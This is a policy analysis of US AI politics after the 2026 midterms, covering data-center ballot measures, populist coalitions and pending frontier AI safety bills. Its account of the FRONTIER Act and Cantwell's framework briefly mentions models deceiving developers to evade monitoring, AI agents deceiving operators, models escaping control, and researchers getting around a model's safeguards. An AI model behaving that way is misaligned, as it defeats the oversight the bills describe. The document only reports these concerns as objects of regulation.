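Published totals differ mainly because they cover different dates. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts the 41 measures on November 3. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds six earlier ones, for a total of 47. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) gives a total of "at least 50", which includes three votes then scheduled for December. Officials in Hollis, Maine, later added another, bringing the total to 51. Hollis votes on December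 8 and Mandan, North Dakota, on December 15. Reason initially reported that the industry's opponents had lost two of the 41 measures, but they lost only one.

Voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 data center measures decided on November 3. They approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 14 others, 13 of which would have helped data centers or expressed support for them.

The 27 approved measures did the following:

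- Five banned data centers completely, in California, Florida and Ohio.
- Twelve banned some of them, usually the largest.
- Three in Maine stopped development for six months.
- Two in Ohio introduced zoning rules, which control where developers can build.
- Two required voters to approve certain large projects.
- Two in Illinois expressed opposition without binding anyone.
- One in Ohio made developers who want certain tax breaks offer financial guarantees.

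Most of these votes took place where people had already organized against a project. In a September count, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in November (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). No state held a statewide vote on data centers. Backers of a constitutional ban on large data centers in Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July and now hope for a vote in November 2027.

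The exceptions show that voters could be selective. In Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected extra reviews for large developments by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor told people not to treat this as a simple referendum on data centers. The measure would not have affected a data center the town had already approved. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that on December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction. The two Clarksville measures covered how to finance the project, including payments in place of taxes, not whether to build it.

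### How a small group can move legislators

An issue can affect what Congress does even if most voters don't rank it first. Public First's Brad Carson wants to assemble small groups of voters who care intensely about AI, a strategy Hashim and colleagues compare to the politics of guns and abortion. Neither has been a top-five issue for most people, but both have enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

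If 3% of the 300,000 voters in a House race care about AI more than any other issue, that is 9,000 people. If two-thirds of them would switch from the incumbent to the challenger over one vote in Congress, the margin would change by 12,000 votes, or four percentage points, which could decide a close race. Even if another 200,000 voters agreed with them, the incumbent could safely ignore those voters if none would switch.

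With the New York Times/Siena figure of 0.5%, the same calculation gives a change of less than one point, which matters in very few districts. The two estimates of how many people care intensely about AI therefore lead to quite different conclusions about how much power those people have.

A small group of voters matters more in a primary. Suppose the 9,000 intense voters are split evenly between the parties, and 60,000 people vote in each primary. If all the intense voters take part, they make up 7.5% of the voters in each primary.

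Voters who feel strongly about an issue also act on it in ways other than voting. Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship with Guns* (2017) found that 21% of gun owners had contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of other adults. Gun owners were also almost three times as likely to have given money to a group that takes a position on gun policy. A legislator's office that gets 200 calls against a bill and three in favor may misjudge what constituents think, or it may correctly judge which of them will remember how the legislator voted.

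The comparison with guns has limits. Gun owners had a large national organization behind them for decades, and they mostly wanted Congress to leave the law alone, so they only had to block new bills. In April 2013, a bill to expand background checks had the support of about nine in ten Americans in polls, but only 54 senators voted for it, six short of the number it needed.

Supporters of a frontier safety law need a much larger coalition than gun owners did, because they are trying to pass a law rather than block one. An intense minority would have a better chance of stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws, since it would need only 41 senators. Over the next two years, that may be the most realistic goal for the voters Carson has in mind.

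People who feel strongly about AI also don't all want the same thing. Some may want to stop a data center from being built near their town, others to keep chatbots away from children, and others to prevent a superhuman system from escaping control. A party can win over the first group without doing anything for the other two.

### Is a vote against data centers a vote for AI safety rules?

Most of the evidence suggests that voters did not care about AI models themselves in 2026. They were angry about electricity bills and nearby construction, and a law that made developers test their models would not address either. Congress could respond to that anger without regulating models. Climate Power, for example, wants the new majority to make technology companies pay for the power they need, run data centers on new clean energy and give communities a say.

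People oppose data centers mostly for local or economic reasons. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that support depended more on the expected effect on a community's quality of life than on any other single factor. In Hart's poll, battleground voters blamed data centers more than anything else for worsening energy prices. The two findings differ on how much energy bills matter, but neither has much to do with catastrophic risk.

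Yet some of the opposition seems to be about AI or the companies behind it. Among the opponents in Milltown's June poll, only 8% knew of a data center near their home, which means few were reacting to noise they could hear. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, researchers included AI development among the factors they asked about, and most people weighed five or more factors. People can vote on a data center's building permit at a town meeting, but not on wider issues such as inequality or the influence of technology billionaires. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a convenient proxy for debates over these issues.

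Voters favor safety rules when pollsters ask about them separately. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technology and national security, asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

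Preemption is less popular. In 2025 YouGov polls commissioned by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, voters opposed federal limits on state AI laws by about three to one. More Trump voters opposed the limits than supported them. The polls asked about blocking state laws, so a deal that replaced those laws with strong federal duties might be more popular.

The wording of a poll question can reverse the result on AI liability. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models caused serious harm. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 59% to 70% of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favor and 46% against after warning respondents of a new state agency, large fines for startups and lost jobs. Voters in both parties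 may like the idea of companies paying for the harm they cause, but an industry campaign could probably weaken support for a particular bill.

Broad support combined with low salience leaves members of Congress mostly free to vote as they choose. A Republican is equally unlikely to lose many votes by voting for mandatory testing or by doing nothing. Rising concern could change this. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 35, it rose from 40% to 55% in two years.

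As data centers become a bigger issue, a deal could also become harder to reach. Newsweek's scores put Republicans and Democrats in Congress close together on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a five-point scale from skeptic to booster. Voters have started to divide as well. In July, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. If Republicans come to see every AI bill as part of the Democratic campaign against data centers, supporters of a frontier safety law will find it harder to win the Republican votes they need in the Senate.

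## Do populists in the two parties want the same AI laws?

Populists describe politics as a fight between ordinary people and a powerful elite. In AI debates, this elite is usually the technology companies and the billionaires who own them. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) finds populists in both parties and writes that those on the left see control of AI, rather than the technology itself, as the main problem. Populists in both parties agree that states should be free to regulate AI and that people should be able to sue AI companies. They disagree about China, jobs and how large a role the federal government should have.

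### The left: Sanders, Casar and some new members

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the strictest AI bill of 2026 in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "matches" makes the ban very broad. Frontier models already equal skilled people at many tasks, so courts might have to decide whether existing models were illegal.

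The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. It still does, because Trump would almost certainly veto it.

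Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have also proposed a bill for a national data center moratorium. After the midterms, Sanders wrote that there were "no more excuses" for Democrats not to pass one. Casar had promised before the election that a Democratic House would bring AI chief executives in for questioning, Hashim and colleagues reported.

Some new members will probably join them, such as Annie Andrews of South Carolina and Micah Lasher of New York, both critics of data centers. Two others, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, wrote AI laws as state legislators, and Wiener's bills included SB 1047. Their expertise should help in committee, but neither is a populist in quite the way Sanders is. Only Andrews would sit in the Senate, where Democrats are short of votes.

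### The right: Hawley, Bannon and Florida

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most active AI populist among Republicans in Congress. At a hearing on September 30, he said that if a recklessly made AI product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He plans a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also have a bill for federal testing of advanced models.

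After the election, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass a data center moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A moratorium would go further than the GRID Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced in February. That bill would make data centers supply their own power so that other customers don't pay for it, but it would let construction continue.

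Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, holds no office but reaches many Trump supporters through his podcast. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported building it. In September 2026 he and Sanders spoke at the same Washington event, where Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

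Florida's Republican leaders have acted on AI at the state level. Governor Ron DeSantis called a federal ban on state AI laws "a subsidy to Big Tech" in November 2025. The next month he proposed giving parents control over their children's chatbot accounts and letting local governments refuse data centers. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, has sued OpenAI. Neither man votes in Congress, and DeSantis leaves office in January. But they give Republican senators a conservative reason to oppose preemption, since broad preemption could block the kind of law DeSantis wants.

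### Where the two groups agree

| Issue | Left populists | Right populists |
|---|---|---|
| State authority | Oppose a state-law moratorium | Oppose it too |
| Child safety | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Hawley agrees, and would ban companion chatbots for minors |
| Lawsuits over AI harm | Want companies held responsible | Hawley wants liability for reckless design |
| Jobs | Shorter working week, tax on automation | Hawley would make employers report AI layoffs |
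| Data centers | National moratorium | Hawley wants a moratorium; DeSantis wants local control |
| Catastrophic risk | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Hawley wants federal testing; Bannon wants a prohibition |
| New federal agencies | A cabinet department for AI | Hawley wants a testing program in the Energy Department |
| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Bannon would cut China off from American AI |

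Populists in the two parties agree most clearly that states should have the authority to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it. Before the vote, he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and sided with the Democrats, according to Caitlin Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

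Republicans' actions before the vote are better evidence. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky signed a letter asking their leader to drop the moratorium, and that Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had concerns. When the moratorium failed, Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

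Child safety has also brought the two groups together. Ocasio-Cortez leads the House version of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Hawley helped introduce an earlier Senate version in 2024. The Senate passed the current version in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). But politicians who are not populists support such bills too, so they are a poor test of whether a populist alliance can pass anything difficult.

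Sanders and Hawley now ask for much the same thing on data centers. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that politicians who want companies to pay their costs should not be confused with those who would stop construction nationwide. The first group is much larger, but even it has struggled to pass a bill. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed making technology companies pay for the power their data centers need. Trump said he would sign the bill, but it failed in the Senate, and Husted blamed Democrats. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the electricity measure then before Congress "relatively toothless", which may be one reason Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win just before an election.

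### Where agreement ends

Populists in the two parties disagree most about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before Congress turns to domestic rules. Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban American companies from doing AI research in China. The two sides could still vote together on chip exports, because the Sanders and Casar bill lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad.

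They also want different things for workers. In October 2025 Sanders published a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His staff used ChatGPT to produce that figure, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. He proposed a 32-hour workweek with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. A month later Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Congress could easily pass the reporting bill first, but very few Republicans would then support Sanders's proposals.

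Hawley's views on federal agencies are less fixed than the table suggests. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated AI models. A new department would be much larger, but he doesn't seem to object to federal approval in principle.

Bannon may be less useful than Sanders to supporters of a bill. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Congress to act, whereas Bannon would rather have Trump use executive power because legislation is complicated and slow. An executive order could satisfy Bannon's supporters, which would leave Republican senators under little pressure to vote for a law.

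### Which Republican senators might vote for a Democratic AI bill?

The election removed several Republicans who might have supplied the four votes a Democratic bill needs. Susan Collins lost. So did Roger Marshall of Kansas, who said in July that he would "certainly support" local data center moratoriums, and Husted, who wrote the electricity bill.

Among the Republicans who remain, public records point to some possible votes. The right-hand column is inference, except for Hawley's support for testing.

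| Senator | What is on record | How the senator might vote |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Sponsored bills on testing and liability | Yes on testing; probably no if the bill overrides state laws broadly |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Cosponsored a 2024 bill for federal review of frontier models | Probably yes on testing |
| Todd Young, Indiana | Joined Schumer's bipartisan AI group; has worked with Maria Cantwell on federal AI standards | Possibly yes on modest testing |
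| Mike Rounds, South Dakota | Wrote to the White House with Cantwell about AI safety; supported the state-law moratorium | Possibly yes, especially with preemption |
| Ashley Moody, Florida | Asked about transparency and incident reporting at the September hearing | Possibly yes on disclosure |
| Katie Britt, Alabama | Cosponsored a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors | Yes on child safety; unclear on frontier models |
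| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | Won reelection with help from Public First | Unclear, because the support shows only what the group hopes for |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Often votes with Democrats on other subjects | Unclear |
| Kevin Cramer, North Dakota | Had concerns about the state-law moratorium | No on broad preemption; unclear on testing |
| Rick Scott, Florida | Had the same concerns, but stressed competition with China at the September hearing | No on broad preemption; probably no on testing |
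| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Signed the letter against the moratorium | No on preemption; probably no on new federal rules |

Blackburn is best left off the list because she ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026. She also made a deal with Cruz and then abandoned it, which shows how risky it is to predict a senator's vote.

The most plausible Republican supporters of a modest testing bill are Senators Hawley, Moran, Young and Rounds. Of the four, only Hawley and Moran have sponsored bills for federal review of frontier models. Moran's bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to guard against models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Young and Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, have acknowledged the need for a federal standard that accounts for state laws, according to Briefly's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*.

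Hawley is the only populist of the four. The other three seem to worry more about national security and technical standards than about the power of AI companies, which makes it harder to win all four votes with one bill. Rounds supported the moratorium on state AI laws (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025) and may want preemption in return for his vote. If Democrats agree, they could lose Hawley's vote and some of their own.

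Republican leaders offer a different route to 60 votes. In September 2026 John Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable care, and let the secretary send government auditors to test their models. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on some of the same risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

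Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said the two sides still had no agreement on a bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). But a bill that Thune and Cruz support could attract many more than four Republicans, and Democrats would no longer depend on Hawley.

### The factions that disagree with the populists

Some Democrats are closer to the AI industry than to Sanders. Jared Moskowitz of Florida won reelection with support from Leading the Future. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, is founding an Innovators Caucus with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican. The two want a federal framework for AI and more influence for small AI companies, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

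Democratic leaders have also been cautious. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) quotes Democratic strategists who thought voters' anger at technology companies was an ideal issue for the party, but Winsor found its leaders reluctant to use it. Left populists have started to pressure fellow Democrats. Guardrails Alliance spent against Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and he lost.

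The split among Republicans is easier to see because Hawley openly disagrees with the White House. In 2025, Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". At Hawley's hearing, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China.

Hawley also differs from some House Republicans on child safety. He and Kat Cammack of Florida reacted differently when a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for making their products addictive, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Politico called Hawley's campaign a "populist push" that was exposing a schism in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

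Republicans who are close to the industry can still vote for AI rules. Thune said in September that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. Large developers might also accept a bill aimed at those threats, but would almost certainly fight Hawley's liability bill.

### Do populists make a law more likely?

Populists make it easier for politicians in either party to support regulation. A Republican who backs testing can point to Hawley and Bannon, and a Democrat can point to them when told that regulation is a left-wing project. Casar said in September that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections".

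Sanders may also help by asking for much more than Congress will accept, because mandatory testing looks mild next to a ban on superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously, then called for "a more measured approach", which lets his group present its own proposals as moderate.

Research gives this argument only partial support. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. But the effect came from the radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, not from its demands. Sanders makes radical demands through ordinary legislation, so the experiments give little reason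 to expect that his bill will help a milder one.

The main argument against the populists is that their demands could drive away votes a bill needs. Suppose 55 Democrats and six Republicans support a plain testing bill, 61 in all. Sponsors then add a national data center moratorium, which wins over one progressive who thought the bill too weak but loses four Democrats and four Republicans. The bill now has 54 votes and can't overcome a filibuster. Hawley's support for a moratorium doesn't help, because he would have voted for the plain bill anyway.

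Strict liability, which would make developers pay for every harm their models cause, could do similar damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended it at Hawley's hearing, but Hawley hasn't proposed it. His plan covers reckless design. Senators who accept testing because it resembles product inspection may reject strict liability.

Republicans may also have learned from the midterms that moving toward regulation won't protect them. Marshall and Husted had each criticized data centers or tried to make them pay more, but Tomorrow Together still spent against both, and both lost. The Democratic wave may explain their defeats, but Republicans deciding whether to support an AI bill in 2027 could reasonably conclude that the left populists will oppose them in 2028 whatever they do.

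So far, the populists have been much better at blocking laws than at passing them. Their opposition helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and they could help block preemption again. To help pass a frontier safety law, they would have to accept one that leaves out most of what they want. Schumer could make that easier by holding a separate vote on data centers, so that a senator who opposes a data center moratorium could still vote for safety testing. Sanders and Casar might resist, because they would have less to bargain with once testing had passed.

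## Could the Congress of 2027 and 2028 pass a frontier safety law?

Congress has a realistic chance of passing a frontier safety law by the end of 2028 if the law requires developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. A law that requires them to get government approval before releasing a model has a much smaller chance, mainly because Trump would probably veto it.

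Members of both parties have already made proposals, and the table compares five of them. Only the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have public text. Both expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced July 23, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Commerce Department, US attorney general, participating state attorneys general | Yes, by emergency order |
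| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 19 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Federal government, through civil penalties | Yes, in an emergency |
| Cantwell's framework, October 7 | Developers of frontier models | Federal standards, continuous testing, audits, incident reports | Undecided | Undecided |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Developers above a set amount of computing power | Submit models for federal testing | Energy Department program, with fines | Yes, if the developer does not comply |
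| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Still under negotiation when the talks stalled | Yes, but the company could go to court |

### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the five. Under U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Any company that trains one would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Bigger companies would have further duties, based on their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

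- **Large developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- **Very large developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

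The auditor and the verifier would have different jobs. If a company's framework promises two rounds of testing on whether its model can help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that the company ran both, and the verifier would assess whether two are enough.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. Companies would also have to report some warning signs. For example, they would have to report a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

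To pass a model, a verifier would have to judge that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a near-certain benefit of $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would consider that risk far too high.

The thresholds also leave gaps. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so one that spends $10 billion on research but has no revenue yet would escape the audits. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models.

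The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the fines at up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could seek them. The states' role matters to Democrats because the commerce secretary, a Trump appointee, would choose the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. If the Justice Department ignored a violation, a Democratic attorney general in California or New York could still bring a case.

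Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. The new version would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By November 29, she had not released the full text, including the exact wording of its safety duties.

### How do the other proposals differ?

The SAFE AI Act's main duties resemble those of the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The bill would also leave room for stricter state laws. Maloy supports bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies'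 work. The three were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text in late November.

Maria Cantwell's framework would give the government a larger role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would then test the models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, while an outside group might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide said negotiators would have to agree on enforcement, which could include criminal penalties.

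Earlier in 2026, Cantwell cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have had NIST develop voluntary testing standards. Her framework, which came a few months later, would make standards and testing compulsory. Young's response will be an early sign of how many Republicans she can win over.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would place AI testing in the Energy Department. Developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power would have to participate, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Descriptions of the bill differ on whether a model would have to pass the tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that companies could not put a model on the market until it met the safety criteria. ObjectSecurity,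 a security company, says developers could not release a model unless they complied with the program, and that violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

ObjectSecurity's description seems to fit the bill's purposes better. The statement of purposes in Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the program as a way to give Congress evidence for later decisions about regulation. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight that could include certification or licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. MIRI likes this requirement because it would push Congress to act again. On this reading, the bill would make testing compulsory right away and leave licensing for a later vote.

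The draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would give companies a general duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, instead of a list of tasks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz said the talks covered biological and nuclear threats, which is narrower than Cantwell's concern with models escaping control.

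### When could the government stop a model?

The power to stop a model can take several forms, which have very different effects when officials do nothing. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1. If the law requires approval, the company has to wait until an agency clears the model, which could take a short-staffed agency months and cost the company money. If the law only lets the government block a release, the company can release the model on March 1 unless officials object, so a slow agency leaves the public exposed to any risks the model poses.

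An emergency order is harder for the government to use than either of these, because officials first have to find that a danger is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization that finds such a danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, or for 90 days after a written finding. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

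Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a separate bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Both the administration and the companies have reason to look closely at the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, because it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the United States restricted Anthropic's models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), this was the first time the country had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.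 The restriction lasted 19 days, well within the 45 days the bill would allow, but the bill would have required officials to state their reasons and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

Officials might avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy. The section would still give companies much more protection than they have now and take away some of the discretion the administration has used.

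### What changes when Cruz loses the chair?

In September 2026, Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board. He had also canceled a Commerce Committee markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

As chair, Cantwell can schedule a hearing on her own framework, and with a majority on the committee, Democrats can send a bill to the floor without Republican votes. She was not part of the talks with Thune, so the Senate's main AI bill may start from a different draft.

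Cruz will keep the powers that every senator has. The Senate passes many bills by *unanimous consent*, which any senator can block by objecting. If he objected, Schumer would have to find 60 votes and floor time. He might need two rounds of cloture, one to start debate on the bill and another to end it, which can take a week or more. A leader will do that for a few important bills a year, but not for every bill a committee approves.

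Cruz also matters because other Republicans may follow him. He has said he would like "independent judges" of AI safety, which sounds close to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. He also wants a federal standard that addresses the differences among state laws. Cantwell could get a bill out of committee without accepting either idea, but she may need to accept one or both to get it through the Senate.

In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to two committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the next version goes to the same two, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren will both have a say in it. The sponsors have already made their task easier by shortening the bill so that fewer committees have jurisdiction over it. Their June draft ran to more than 250 pages and included education and workforce programs, according to a Cato Institute summary. The July bill kept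 only the parts related to the Commerce Department.

### What do companies and outside groups want?

The largest developers say they want a federal law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for one, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group that favors AI safeguards. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI released its blueprint on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI's blueprint includes model evaluations, transparency reports and outside audits.

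Companies whose blueprints call for audits in general can still oppose a particular bill and lobby against its audit terms. Trade groups also tend to be more cautious than their members. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology companies, wants one national standard and was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned in March that rules too strict for the risk could face legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reports.

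The FRONTIER Act has won over some former critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its effect on state laws and strengthened its audits (Capitol Releases). Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far (Capitol Releases). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed, though he opposed the draft's broad preemption of state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

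Audits also raise a practical problem because few organizations can do them, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for them exists yet. ARI wants the government to do the audits first and hand them over to approved private firms later. The FRONTIER Act would instead license private verifiers from the start and have Congress's auditors report every year on whether those verifiers are independent of the industry. If only two or three firms qualified and their main customers were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keeping those firms independent would be hard, whatever their licenses required.

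Third Way, a center-left think tank, goes further and supports mandatory vetting before release. Its *Check Before Launch* argues that decisions to clear a model should depend on evidence, not on the developer's relationship with the White House. It points out that the government restricted an Anthropic model but treated an OpenAI model with similar capabilities very differently.

Libertarians want much less. The modest bill that Londono favors could rule out approval before release but leave room for a disclosure law.

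### How soon do analysts expect a law?

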